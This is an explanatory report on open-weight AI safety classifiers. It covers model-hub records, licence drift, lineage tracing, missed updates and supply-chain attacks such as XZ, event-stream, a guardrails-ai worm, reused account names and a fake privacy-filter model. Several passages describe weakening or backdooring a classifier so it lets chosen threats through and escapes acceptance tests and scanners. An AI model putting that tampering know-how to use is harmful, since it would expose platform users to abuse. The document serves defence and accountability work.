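Withholding the weights prevents anyone from altering the real classifier and passing the result to a platform that trusts it. It also prevents offenders from testing images against a private copy until one gets through, and lets OpenAI correct a fault for every user at once.

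It does much less about hidden relaxation. An approved organisation could name the classifier in its safety policy and then act on only a few of its flags. The reporting requirement might expose this if someone compared the number of images an organisation submitted with the number it reported, since submitting millions and reporting none would look odd.

Users also lose the ability to adapt the classifier, and OpenAI's own results suggest a reason they might want to. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed images in the first group two and a half to four times as often. An organisation could lower its threshold, but that would add false alarms on images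 of all groups. Only OpenAI can retrain the model to narrow the gap.

In this field, though, few outsiders could retrain the classifier even with the weights, because possessing the necessary images is a crime in most of the world. OpenAI itself depended on the National Center for access to them. Researchers who downloaded the classifier would also have almost nothing they could lawfully test it on, so open weights alone would probably not have revealed the racial gap.

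The gap is public because OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier, a document describing its training data, its results by demographic group and its known limitations. ROOST says the card is the first for any classifier of this kind, and that it discloses weaker results on the youngest children and a lack of testing on video. ROOST isn't neutral, because it helps organisations get access to the classifier and one of its staff co-wrote Rodriguez and colleagues' article. But both articles draw attention to the card's least flattering results.

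A card is still the maker's account of its own product. In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of these tools. For that work, a tester needs lawful access to the images and permission to send them to each classifier, but doesn't need the weights.

Hosted classifiers can also drift. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its general moderation service and warns that users may have to recalibrate their thresholds. The child-abuse classifier's name in the API ends in "latest", which suggests it may change in the same way. Deployers that use a hosted classifier have to repeat their tests whenever the provider changes the model, unlike those with downloaded weights, who can keep the version they tested.

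Some arrangements fall between open release and hosting by the supplier. Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* describes a version that customers host themselves, which lets a platform share less of its users' data with the supplier. The supplier still chooses its customers and can set conditions by contract.

The case for withholding weights is unusually strong for child-abuse images, because the content is illegal almost everywhere and few people can lawfully test or retrain a classifier for it. The case is much weaker for hate speech or drug advice, because researchers can assemble their own test messages and a charity that advises drug users needs a classifier to make different decisions than a school does. If Meta had offered Llama Guard only through an API, that would have stopped strangers from publishing weakened copies, but also stopped the operator in Jakarta from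 retraining it on Indonesian messages.

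## Forks, lost records and missed updates

Suppose the operator in Jakarta retrains Llama Guard on Indonesian messages and publishes the copy on Hugging Face. Developers at a shopping app in Surabaya need an Indonesian classifier, find the copy and have to decide whether to trust it. They can read the copy's page on the hub, but the operator wrote almost all of that page and could have left most of it blank.

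### What a model hub records

A model's page has two parts. The metadata is a short structured list that software can read, and the model card is a free-form document for people. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, describe the main metadata fields. For the Indonesian copy, they might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What a deployer still can't tell |
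|---|---|---|
| Parent | fine-tune of Llama Guard 3 8B | what the training changed besides the language |
| Licence | MIT | whether the parent's licence allowed that choice |
| Language | Indonesian | the recall in Indonesian, and how much is left in English |
| Task | text generation | which policy the copy applies |
| Dataset | a name, or nothing | how many messages it contains and who labelled them |

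None of these fields holds the written policy, the threshold or a message-by-message comparison with the parent model. Two copies of Llama Guard could have identical metadata even if one catches 90% of threats and the other 30%.

The operator could put all of this in the model card, but many publishers write little. Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata of all 1.86 million public models on Hugging Face and the full text of every card. About 67% of the models had a card. The median card was 238 words long, and the shortest was 11 characters.

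The researchers then linked each model to the parent named in its metadata to build family trees. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, a general language model, has 147 members. IBM's original has 18 direct children, 5 of them fine-tuned copies and 13 compressed ones. Only two of the 18 have descendants of their own, but the tree spans five generations. The deepest trees on the hub span nearly 40 generations.

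Model cards get shorter further down a model's family tree. Almost every model with a declared relative has a card, but a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that training software wrote at least part of the text.

A compressed copy may need only a short model card that links to the parent's card. A retuned classifier needs more than that, because the parent's test results are for weights the retuner has since changed.

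Information about training data is often missing too. The dataset that publishers named most often in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot was "imagefolder", the generic label that Hugging Face's software gives to a folder of images. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the hub's download history and found that models with disclosed training data received 79% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025.

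The most downloaded model on the hub in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot was a safety classifier, Falconsai/nsfw_image_detection, which detects explicit images. Its download count may greatly overstate its number of users, because Longpre and colleagues found that outdated software keeps downloading old models automatically without really using them. They counted at most one download per user per day, and only in the first year after a model's creation. By that count, the detector was not among the ten most downloaded models. But the one-year rule also discards real use of older models, so the detector's true rank is unclear.

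### Licences that change on the way

Researchers can trace licences from one model to the next more easily than most other parts of the record, because publishers declare them in a standard tag. But according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), only about 650,000 of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face had a licence.

Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licences differed in 15% of them, or about 48,000. Most of the changes went in one direction. The researchers could order the 20 most common licences, starting mostly with restrictive and commercial ones, so that 84% of the changes moved down the list. For example, Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the same terms. When publishers replaced it, they most often chose Apache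 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences with neither condition.

Licence terms also disappear when developers build a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Python code on GitHub for the names of 9,112 popular models. They kept the 136,375 projects whose code ran a model and compared each project's licence with the licences of the models it used. Of the 362,424 links between a model and a project whose licences they could classify, 35.5% dropped restrictions that the model's licence imposed. Projects kept licences written for machine learning, which often restrict use, in only 0.4% of cases.

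The 35.5% depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues' rules require an application to include the model's terms even if its own code has a different licence. The figure was 3.2% under the rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool, which don't cover the special terms of machine-learning licences. Many of these applications probably contain only the model's name and download the model from the hub when they run, in which case users can still find the terms there.

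A licence is one of the easiest parts of a model's record to copy into a project. If developers rarely copy it, they probably also leave out warnings, such as one that the model misses threats in Javanese. Neither study tracked such warnings, so this is a guess.

### Tracing an undeclared parent

Laufer and colleagues could count a model as a derivative only if its publisher had named the parent. If the publisher hides or forgets to name the parent, other people have to work it out from the model itself.

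They can start by comparing outputs. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, evaluated an existing test of this kind on 16 families of language models. The test compared each of 160 derivatives with its own base model and with the 15 other base models. It recognised 146 of the 160 true relationships and made one false match in the 2,400 comparisons with other base models.

That is good enough for a dispute about one suspicious copy, but much less useful for searching a whole hub. At one false match in 2,400, a search of 1.86 million models would produce about 775 false matches. If the hub held 500 real derivatives of Llama Guard, the test would find about 456 of them, so most of its matches would be wrong. The false-match rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single error. An auditor could also avoid many false matches by first excluding models of the wrong type and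 size.

Such a test can show that two models are related, but not which came first. Li and colleagues' own method identifies the parent by comparing both models' weights with those of a third model from the same family. As a simplified example, suppose each model has only two weights and can be plotted as a point. The parent is at (0, 0), and separate training runs have moved one child to (1, 0) and another to (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are 90 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the other child are 45 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.71. The method compares the cosines measured from the two models being tested and picks the model with the lower value as the parent.

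It picked the right parent in 95.3% of its decisions. It was less accurate at telling parent-child pairs from sibling pairs, averaging 82.4% across the two types. The correct answers came from Hugging Face's metadata, so these figures measure agreement with what publishers declared.

The parent of a lightly retuned copy is harder to identify. Li and colleagues' formula implies that if the two training runs moved in slightly similar directions, with a cosine of 0.1, the method picks the wrong parent whenever the copy has moved less than a fifth as far as the third model. A subtly weakened Llama Guard might well be that close to the original.

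Repeated retuning also makes a model harder to trace to its ancestor. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, score how well a suspected child's behavior, combined with the change in its weights, accounts for the parent's behavior. In families of small image classifiers, the scores clustered at 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. The scores could therefore distinguish four generations, but the deepest model family trees on Hugging Face have nearly ten times as many.

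These methods can trace a copy to its original, but they don't measure what the copy detects. An auditor could prove that a classifier comes from Llama Guard without knowing whether it still catches 90% of threats. But if someone finds a fault in the original, an auditor who knows its descendants can tell which copies to test.

### Missed fixes in software forks

Open-source developers have copied and altered each other's projects for decades, so there is better evidence about what happens to the copies. Most forks on GitHub are temporary copies that developers make to propose changes to the original. A hard fork is a copy that its owners keep developing separately.

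*How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2020) used automatic rules to find 15,306 hard forks among GitHub's 47 million forks. In a manual check of 300, about 95% were correctly identified. Only 2,477 of the hard forks (16%) had ever sent changes to the original project or taken changes from it, and 1,889 (12%) had taken any. The real shares are probably somewhat higher, because developers can copy a change in ways that leave no trace in the project's history.

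The researchers also interviewed 18 maintainers. Several wanted to follow changes in the original but weren't doing so. One said the two versions had become too different to merge larger changes, and others found it a burden to monitor the original. More than half had made their copy to contribute to the original, and continued separately when its maintainers rejected or ignored their work. In *Reuse and maintenance practices among divergent forks in three software ecosystems*, Businge, Openja and colleagues (2022) likewise found little exchange of code between forks and originals in Android, JavaScript and .NET projects.

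Many forks lacked bug fixes they needed. In *PaReco*, Ramkisoen, Businge and colleagues studied 182 pairs of an original project and a fork, both still active. Their tool took each bug fix from one project and looked for the faulty lines in the other. Of the originals' 7,381 fixes, it classified 2,111 as relevant to the fork. Many of the others were in programming languages the tool couldn't process or in files the fork didn't have. Of the relevant fixes, 957 (45%) were missing entirely, spread over 72 of the 182 forks. Missing fixes, including those the originals lacked from their forks, were 52 weeks old on average.

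Some missing fixes are trivial. One of Ramkisoen and colleagues' examples only removes a compiler warning. *MOVis* (2026), which presents a tool for examining such gaps, describes a change missing from LinkedIn's fork of Apache Kafka, a data-streaming system. The change removed a function that Kafka's developers no longer wanted, so the main effect on LinkedIn of missing it may have been extra maintenance.

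Sometimes the original's maintainers leave, and there are no more fixes to take. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) summarises research by Miller and colleagues on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. They found that maintainers often abandoned even widely used packages, which directly exposed hundreds of thousands of projects. Most of those projects never removed or replaced the abandoned package. Projects were more likely to do so if they had more mature management or if the package had a public notice of its abandonment.

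### One Llama Guard upgrade

This evidence applies only in part to classifiers, because an improved classifier is a whole new set of weights, with no separate piece for each improvement. A fix to source code is a piece of text that a developer can read and add to a fork without the original's other changes, though even that can be difficult. *Refactoring-Aware Patch Integration Across Structurally Divergent Java Forks* (2025) examines 14 pairs of projects whose structures have diverged, so the code that a fix refers to may have moved or been renamed.

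Suppose a hospital had retuned Llama Guard 2 to permit medical advice before Meta released Llama Guard 3 in 2024. The new version had 14 harm categories instead of 11, because Meta had added defamation, elections and the abuse of code interpreters, which let a chatbot run programs. Defamation became the fifth category, which moved the later ones down the list. The code S10 had meant suicide and self-harm, but it now meant hate, and suicide and self-harm became S11.

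To upgrade, the hospital first has to find its old training messages and convert their category codes. It also has to reread the messages labelled safe, because some may fall into the three new categories. Rereading 6,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take 50 hours. The hospital can then repeat the training and test the result against Llama Guard 3. Finally, it has to update the software that acts on the labels. If that software still sends every S10 message to a crisis team, the team will start receiving hate speech, and messages about suicide will go somewhere else.

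A hospital that has lost its training messages can't repeat the training until it has labelled new ones, by hand or with its old copy of the classifier.

The hospital may be able to reuse its old LoRA adapter instead of training a new one. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 both have eight billion parameters in the same arrangement, so an adapter trained on the first should attach to the second without an error, and it might work. Shang and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding or subtracting the weight changes from one task raised or lowered a model's performance on that task. But the hospital fitted its adapter to the old weights, so it would have to test the combination as thoroughly as a newly trained copy. The adapter would not fit Llama Guard 4, which has twelve billion parameters.

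The hospital may also have good reasons to stay with the old version. It can't take only the improvements it wants, and a new version may do worse in some areas, as Llama Guard 4 did on hate speech in Kang and colleagues' tests.

Downstream users can also easily miss an upgrade. Updates to an npm package normally appear under the same name, but Meta gives each generation of Llama Guard its own page, so code that loads Llama Guard 2 by name will keep loading it. Ramkisoen and colleagues' tool searches a fork for faulty lines, but no one can search a retuned classifier for a missing improvement in the same way. The hospital has to run its copy and the new version of the original model on the same messages, then count those that only the new version gets right under the hospital's own policy.

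Retuned classifiers therefore probably miss improvements even more often than software forks miss fixes. A researcher could check this using family trees like those of Laufer and colleagues, by listing everyone who published a derivative of Llama Guard 2 and then counting how many published an equivalent for a later version.

### Who updates open classifiers

Of the six families compared at the start, only IBM's Granite Guardian has a latest version from 2026. Much of the recent work has come from other makers, including Zentropi, Musubi and Mistral.

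Downloaded weights keep working without maintenance, whereas the users of a hosted service such as Google's Perspective API would all lose access if the provider shut it down. A classifier with no new releases may be finished rather than abandoned, but outsiders can't easily tell which. The npm evidence suggests that more deployers would look for a replacement if makers announced that they had stopped work.

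ROOST does some of the upkeep that no single maker would do. It maintains a collection of open safety models and, with Musubi, published a guide to choosing and combining models, for example by having a small model pass difficult cases to a larger one. The two organisations also arranged a workshop for 27 October 2026 where participants could run their own policy through several models and see where the results differed. Ponak and colleagues say such shared work is needed because "no single team's testing covers every platform." They planned to feed the workshop's findings back into the collection.

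Such testing can reveal that a classifier is out of date, but someone still has to retrain it. The collection includes other organisations' models, such as Musubi's PolicyLM and Roblox's classifier for personal information, and ROOST depends on those organisations for new versions. ROOST's guide suggests choosing a model by its accuracy on the deployer's own policy, its cost, its speed and how easily the deployer can steer it. A deployer should also ask who will retrain the model when the language changes, and with what data.

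*An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* reports that volunteer groups adopt some abandoned packages. This can work well if the volunteers are honest, but attackers have taken over neglected projects too. A group that adopted a classifier would need labelled messages as well as the weights. The Allen Institute published WildGuard's training data, so volunteers could add recent messages to it and train a successor. For Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian, they would have only the weights, so retuning would carry a greater risk of forgetting. WildGuard, which has gone longest without a new version, is therefore the easiest of the four for outsiders to renew.

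## Compromised copies and dependencies

Even if the operator in Jakarta tests its Indonesian classifier carefully and describes it honestly, the shopping app in Surabaya may install a different model. An outsider could steal the operator's password and replace the weights on the model hub with altered ones. The model's name and card would stay the same, so the app's developers would see nothing unusual. This is a compromise, a change that an outsider makes without the knowledge of the retuner or the deployer.

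An operator can check for a compromise by comparing the published file with the copy it kept. If the files differ and nobody on its staff uploaded a new version, someone else did. Weakening, by contrast, is the retuner's own choice. A stranger who trains a copy of Llama Guard to miss threats and publishes it from their own account is that copy's retuner, so this is weakening even if they lie about it. Publishing it while posing as Meta would be a compromise.

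An attacker can tamper with the files that load a model. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as numbers, so opening the file can run malicious code. A newer format, safetensors, stores the weights without instructions. Some models also come with scripts for the user to run. Attackers who use these routes usually want passwords or money, and the classifier may keep working normally.

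An attacker can instead alter the model's weights so that it lets certain threats through. The altered weights are only numbers, and software loads them normally.

Attackers can also target the name an app uses to fetch a model. The app's code probably contains only the operator's account name and the model's name, so whoever controls that account decides what the app installs.

### How attackers inherit trust

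Two attacks on ordinary software show how an outsider can get hold of a trusted name without stealing anything. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues) reports that the JavaScript package event-stream averaged about two million downloads a week in 2018. Its author, dominictarr, says in *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018) that he wrote it for fun, had moved on long before, and got "literally nothing from maintaining a popular package." When a stranger offered to take over, the offer looked like help, and sharing publishing rights was common practice.

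On 9 September 2018 the new maintainer made event-stream depend on another package, flatmap-stream, which contained the malicious code. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that this code was encrypted in a file disguised as test data. The decryption key was the description of the project that imported it, so the code could decrypt itself only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. There it stole the keys of accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Developers of other programs could have run the package without seeing any sign of the attack. npm's security team learned of it on 26 November, 11 weeks after the change. Copay's team first said that it had released no affected versions, but later confirmed that it had.

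The attack on XZ Utils, compression tools included in many Linux systems, took much longer. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement, followed by more. In 2022, people who appear nowhere else on the internet began emailing the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to complain about slow progress and demand a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited his ability to care for the project, and that it was an unpaid hobby. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

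Jia Tan published a version of the compression software XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor on 24 February 2024, after more than two years of useful work on the project. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on certain Linux servers without logging in. Part of it was in test files, and the script that activated it was only in the packaged release, so someone who read the public source code would not have found the whole attack. Debian and Fedora had already put the compromised version into test versions of their systems when an engineer, Andres Freund, exposed the backdoor 34 days after its release. In a message quoted on the mailing list oss-sec (2024), Freund mentions logins that used a lot of processor time.

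A smaller change by Jia Tan comes closer to what an attacker might do to a classifier. When someone builds XZ from source, a script compiles a small test program to check whether the system supports Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can access. Jia Tan added a typo that stopped the test program from compiling, so the check always failed and XZ was built without this safeguard. It still compressed files normally.

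Jia Tan is hard to call an outsider, having held a legitimate maintainer's access. But the case is a compromise under the definition used here, because neither Collin, who had granted that access, nor the people who installed the software knew what it was for.

Volunteers who take over an abandoned software package inherit its name and its users. Those who took over a classifier would also inherit its published test results. Programmers can compare two versions of a program line by line, but nobody can tell which harms a retrained classifier now misses by reading its weights. The large releasers have paid staff, so an abandoned classifier is more likely to be one that a volunteer retuned for a less widely spoken language before changing jobs.

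### A malicious release of guardrails-ai

Attacks on packages have since reached software that developers use to make AI systems safer. Guardrails AI is a Python framework for building AI applications, including checks on a model's inputs and outputs. NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, records that an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on the evening of 11 May 2026. Security researchers spotted it within about two hours, and PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, quarantined the project.

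The package contained a worm. It stole credentials and then spread to every package those credentials could reach, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. In an advisory republished by the Luxembourg security centre CIRCL (2026), the maintainers told anyone who had installed version 0.10.1 to treat the machine as compromised and replace its access keys.

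These records contain no evidence that the worm altered a classifier. But if the operator in Jakarta had installed the worm on a computer that held a key to its Hugging Face account, the thieves could have replaced the Indonesian weights without changing the operator's code. A deployer is therefore exposed to risk from every package on the retuner's machines, and has no way to inspect those packages.

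### Flagged models in other people's projects

The largest count of unsafe models in use comes from *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), which started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Most of the relevant flags concern files that can run code when software opens them. Others concern unsafe operations while the model is running, or backdoors built into its structure. The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name and used Hugging Face's records to find derivatives and web applications.

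| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories, 21,313 mentions |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| As the parent of fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The flagged model mentioned most often, in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The flagged model with the most derivatives, 100 of them, is YOLO11, an image recognition model published by its developer, Ultralytics. Neither looks like an attacker's work. Many flags probably mark a risky file format rather than an attack, so the table is better evidence of how far an unsafe file can spread than of how many projects have installed malware.

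Apart from test models, developers mentioned a sentiment classifier most often. It sorts text by mood, which makes it similar to a safety classifier. Developers name it in 449 repositories and 82 web applications, and it has 24 fine-tuned derivatives. Only four of those switched to safetensors, while the rest kept the parent's older format. Someone who retunes a classifier can therefore pass on a file problem they never examined, along with their intended changes. Of all 419 derivatives, 43 had flags of their own. Scanners hadn't checked most of the sentiment classifier's derivatives, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that their files are safe.

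Nguyen and colleagues then studied how developers load these models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding tests, and replaced every flagged name with the same marker. Software turned each file into a graph of the variables, functions and conditions where the name was used. A second program searched the graphs for recurring patterns and found 809, which the researchers reduced to 195 and sorted into four groups. Developers passed the name directly to a loading function, stored it in a variable first, sent it through a function of their own, or loaded the model only if some condition held.

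None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from or whether its files had changed. Even the conditions were about convenience, such as whether the computer already had a copy. Some projects may still check. The search kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software framework, so it could have missed checks that only a few projects make, and a company may scan its models with a separate tool that never appears in the code. The result is still convincing as a description of ordinary practice in open-source projects.

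Nguyen and colleagues examined 554 places where code loaded a flagged model through a function relevant to its flag, and 553 lacked the matching safeguard. In 272 of them, the developer couldn't turn one on because the loading function didn't offer it. In another 261, the developer had left out or disabled an available safeguard. Leaving it out isn't always dangerous, because PyTorch, one of the main frameworks, has applied its own safeguard by default since version 2.6, released in 2025.

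The GitHub figures could also be too high or too low as a measure of use. A name in a file doesn't mean anyone runs the file, and the search couldn't find names that a program assembles as it runs.

Protect AI's scanners flag unsafe files and built-in backdoors but don't measure recall, which is their main limit for safety classifiers. A copy of Llama Guard trained to miss half of all threats could pass without a flag if saved in safetensors, whereas an excellent classifier in a pickle file might get one. Of the problems the scanners flag, backdoors are the closest to altered detection, since they change a model's output when a particular input appears. But none of the 289 flagged models in the researchers' study of code had a backdoor flag.

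### Reused names and a fake privacy filter

Software fetches a model from Hugging Face by its author's account name and the model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that the name of a deleted account became available again. Anyone could then register it, upload a model under the old model's name, and wait for other people's software to download it.

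Suppose a larger firm buys the operator in Jakarta, moves the Indonesian classifier to its own account and deletes the operator's old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so the app in Surabaya keeps working and its developers have no reason to edit their code. If an attacker then registers the old account name and recreates the model there, the redirect stops and the app downloads the attacker's version. If the operator had deleted its account without moving the model, the app would have failed with an error first, and someone would probably have investigated.

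Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two commercial platforms that offer models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They found models in both catalogues whose authors' accounts no longer existed, registered one of the available account names for each platform, and uploaded a model that connected back to their server. Both platforms deployed it, which gave the researchers access to the environment where it ran. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names open to takeover. Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment.

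These were the researchers' own demonstrations. They show that the attack worked in 2025, and leave open whether criminals have used it.

Criminals have used lookalike names. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and masks personal data in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a fake, which it describes in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The fake's model card was nearly identical to OpenAI's, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, but had added instructions to run a script.

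The script printed invented training results so that it appeared to be working. It then called a function that was named as a file integrity check but fetched commands from the internet. On Windows, these commands installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On other systems, the function failed without an error message.

The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks both numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had usernames that followed one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. A deployer who chooses a classifier by popularity therefore relies on numbers that an attacker can fake in less than a day. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

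This is the closest known case to a compromised safety classifier, but OpenAI's model detects personal data rather than harmful content. The attackers stole from the people who installed the fake, and there is no sign that they altered what it detected. No outsider is known to have secretly altered what a safety classifier in real use detects.

That may be because such attacks are rare. Stolen passwords and Bitcoin are worth money straight away, while a classifier that misses fraud is worth money only to someone running a fraud on a platform that uses it. But the attack would also be hard to notice. Freund found the XZ backdoor because logins were slow, and a program that steals passwords has to send them somewhere. A classifier whose recall has fallen from 90% to 80% runs at the same speed and sends nothing. The only sign is that more harmful messages get through, which the app's developers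 might attribute to a temporary rise in abuse.

### What signatures, pinned versions and scans prove

Developers have three standard defences against compromised software, and each settles a narrower question than whether a classifier works.

| Defence | What it establishes | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | who published the file, and that it hasn't changed since | that the publisher was honest, or that the classifier detects harm |
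| Pinned version | that the software loads the same version every time | that this version was sound to begin with |
| File scan | that the file contains no dangerous code the scanner recognises | that the model behaves as described |

To sign a file, the publisher's software computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then uses the publisher's secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the file. If the operator in Jakarta signed its weights, and the app checked the signature before loading them, a thief who had only the operator's Hugging Face password could not get the app to load replacement weights.

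Signing did not prevent the XZ attack because the attacker was a maintainer. Collin's statement about the attack, posted under the username Larhzu (2024), confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the backdoored releases, so the signatures were genuine. Similarly, the operator's signature would be just as valid on a classifier that catches 30% of threats as on one that catches 90%.

Pinning means telling the software to load one exact version of a model instead of the newest. On Hugging Face, a developer does this by adding the version's identifier to the line of code that fetches the model. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning as a defense against reused names, since an attacker who recreates a model under its old name can't easily recreate the old version's identifier, so the download fails. They also advise deployers of important systems to keep a checked copy in their own storage.

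An attack on another AI package, LiteLLM, which connects applications to many language models, shows the benefit of pinning dependencies. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were unaffected because it pinned its dependencies and didn't use the compromised versions.

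Waiting before an upgrade helps for the same reason. A rule against installing anything less than a week old would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM and guardrails-ai, which other people caught within hours. It would not have stopped event-stream, which went undetected for 11 weeks, or XZ, which went undetected for 34 days. It would also do little against altered weights unless someone else tested the new version during that week. A deployer who pins a version and never updates it also misses improvements to the original classifier.

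Scanners are useful against pickle files and malicious scripts, and Hugging Face shows some of their results on a model's page. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that scanners can miss tampering that changes only how a model behaves. Scanners are also software with access to a developer's systems. LiteLLM's team believes its attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that ran automatically during its release process.

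When someone reports a vulnerable JavaScript or Python package, tools such as npm audit and Dependabot warn the projects that use it. Nguyen and colleagues found no similar tool that warns developers when they load a flagged model. They suggest putting the warning in the few download functions that most frameworks share, so that one change would reach many projects.

None of this replaces an acceptance test on labelled messages, but pinning keeps the results of such a test valid for longer. If the app's developers test one version of the classifier and record its hash, a matching hash next month means they are running the weights they tested. The old results still hold for those messages, as long as the prompt, the threshold and the surrounding software have not changed.

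An acceptance test is weaker against a deliberate, narrow change. Suppose an attacker's version newly misses one harmful message in 1,000. A test on 700 harmful messages has an even chance of including none of the affected ones, and one extra miss wouldn't make the copy fail anyway. If the change affects only messages containing a phrase the attacker chose, a random test will almost never find it. A reliable record of who trained the weights and who has handled them since is more useful against this kind of tampering than another thousand test messages.

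Retuning makes such a record harder to keep. A deployer who uses the original Llama Guard can compare its hash with that of the file on Meta's page, and a match rules out any change since Meta uploaded it. The hash of a fully fine-tuned copy will never match, because training changed the weights, so the deployer can't tell the retuner's changes from an intruder's. If the operator in Jakarta published a LoRA adapter instead, the app could fetch the base weights from Meta, check their hash, and take only the adapter from the operator. The adapter could still change any decision, so it would need its own signature and a full test. But an intruder would have one small file to tamper with instead of the whole model.

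## Who is responsible for a retuned classifier

A software vendor retrains an open safety classifier so that its health app stops blocking questions about medicines. All the training messages are harmless and correctly labelled. The vendor checks only that these questions now get through. But the training has also made the classifier much worse at recognising messages about self-harm. A clinic buys the app. When a patient tells the app that they want to die, it replies with advice about sleep instead of alerting a nurse, and the patient comes to serious harm.

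An investigator of this hypothetical case could use good records to find out who changed the weights and when. Those records wouldn't be enough to decide who is responsible, because "responsible" has several meanings and each may fit a different party.

### Five kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this point with a story about a drunken sea captain. The captain was responsible for his ship's safety because that was his job, and for its loss because his drinking caused it. According to *Hart on Responsibility*, Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility": role, cause, liability and the capacity to answer for one's actions. For the clinic's case, it also helps to separate blame and accountability.

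| Kind | Question | Who might hold it here |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Whose acts or omissions contributed to the harm? | the releaser, the vendor and the clinic |
| Role responsibility | Whose job was it to prevent this? | the clinic's head of patient safety |
| Blame | Who was at fault, with no good excuse? | the vendor's manager, who launched without testing for self-harm |
| Liability | Who has to pay? | the vendor's company, through its insurer |
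| Accountability | Who has to explain what happened, and to whom? | the clinic's director, to the patient and the regulator |

The releaser contributed to the harm by publishing the classifier, but that alone does not put them at fault. The head of patient safety may have done their job properly, for instance if they asked the vendor for test results and received misleading ones. The insurer pays even though it did nothing wrong. The director has to explain the failure even if they started work after it happened.

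In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) treat accountability as a relationship, an idea they take from the political scientist Mark Bovens. One party owes explanations to another, which Bovens calls the forum, and the forum can question, judge and perhaps punish that party. Cooper and colleagues note that the accountable party may be someone who didn't directly cause the harm but has the money, knowledge or position to answer for it.

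Under Hart's remaining sense of responsibility, capacity, the classifier can be a cause of the harm but can't deserve blame for it, because it has no intentions. Saying "the AI missed it" describes the failure but doesn't identify who was at fault.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against treating responsibility as only liability, as people often do. Liability comes up after someone has been hurt, but a retuner also needs to know beforehand what they ought to do. The two main arguments about retuned classifiers are largely about that.

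### The case for the last modifier

The first argument puts responsibility on whoever changed the classifier last and whoever runs it:

1. The retuner and the deployer control the classifier's final behaviour.
2. They can test it in the setting where people will use it.
3. Whoever controls a thing and can test it answers for it.
4. So the retuner and the deployer answer for the retuned classifier.

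Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. The participants believed that control over a system's effects grows as someone adapts it to a particular use. One had assembled a translation demo from other people's components. He said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side" and expected the next engineer to know about bias in translations and deal with it.

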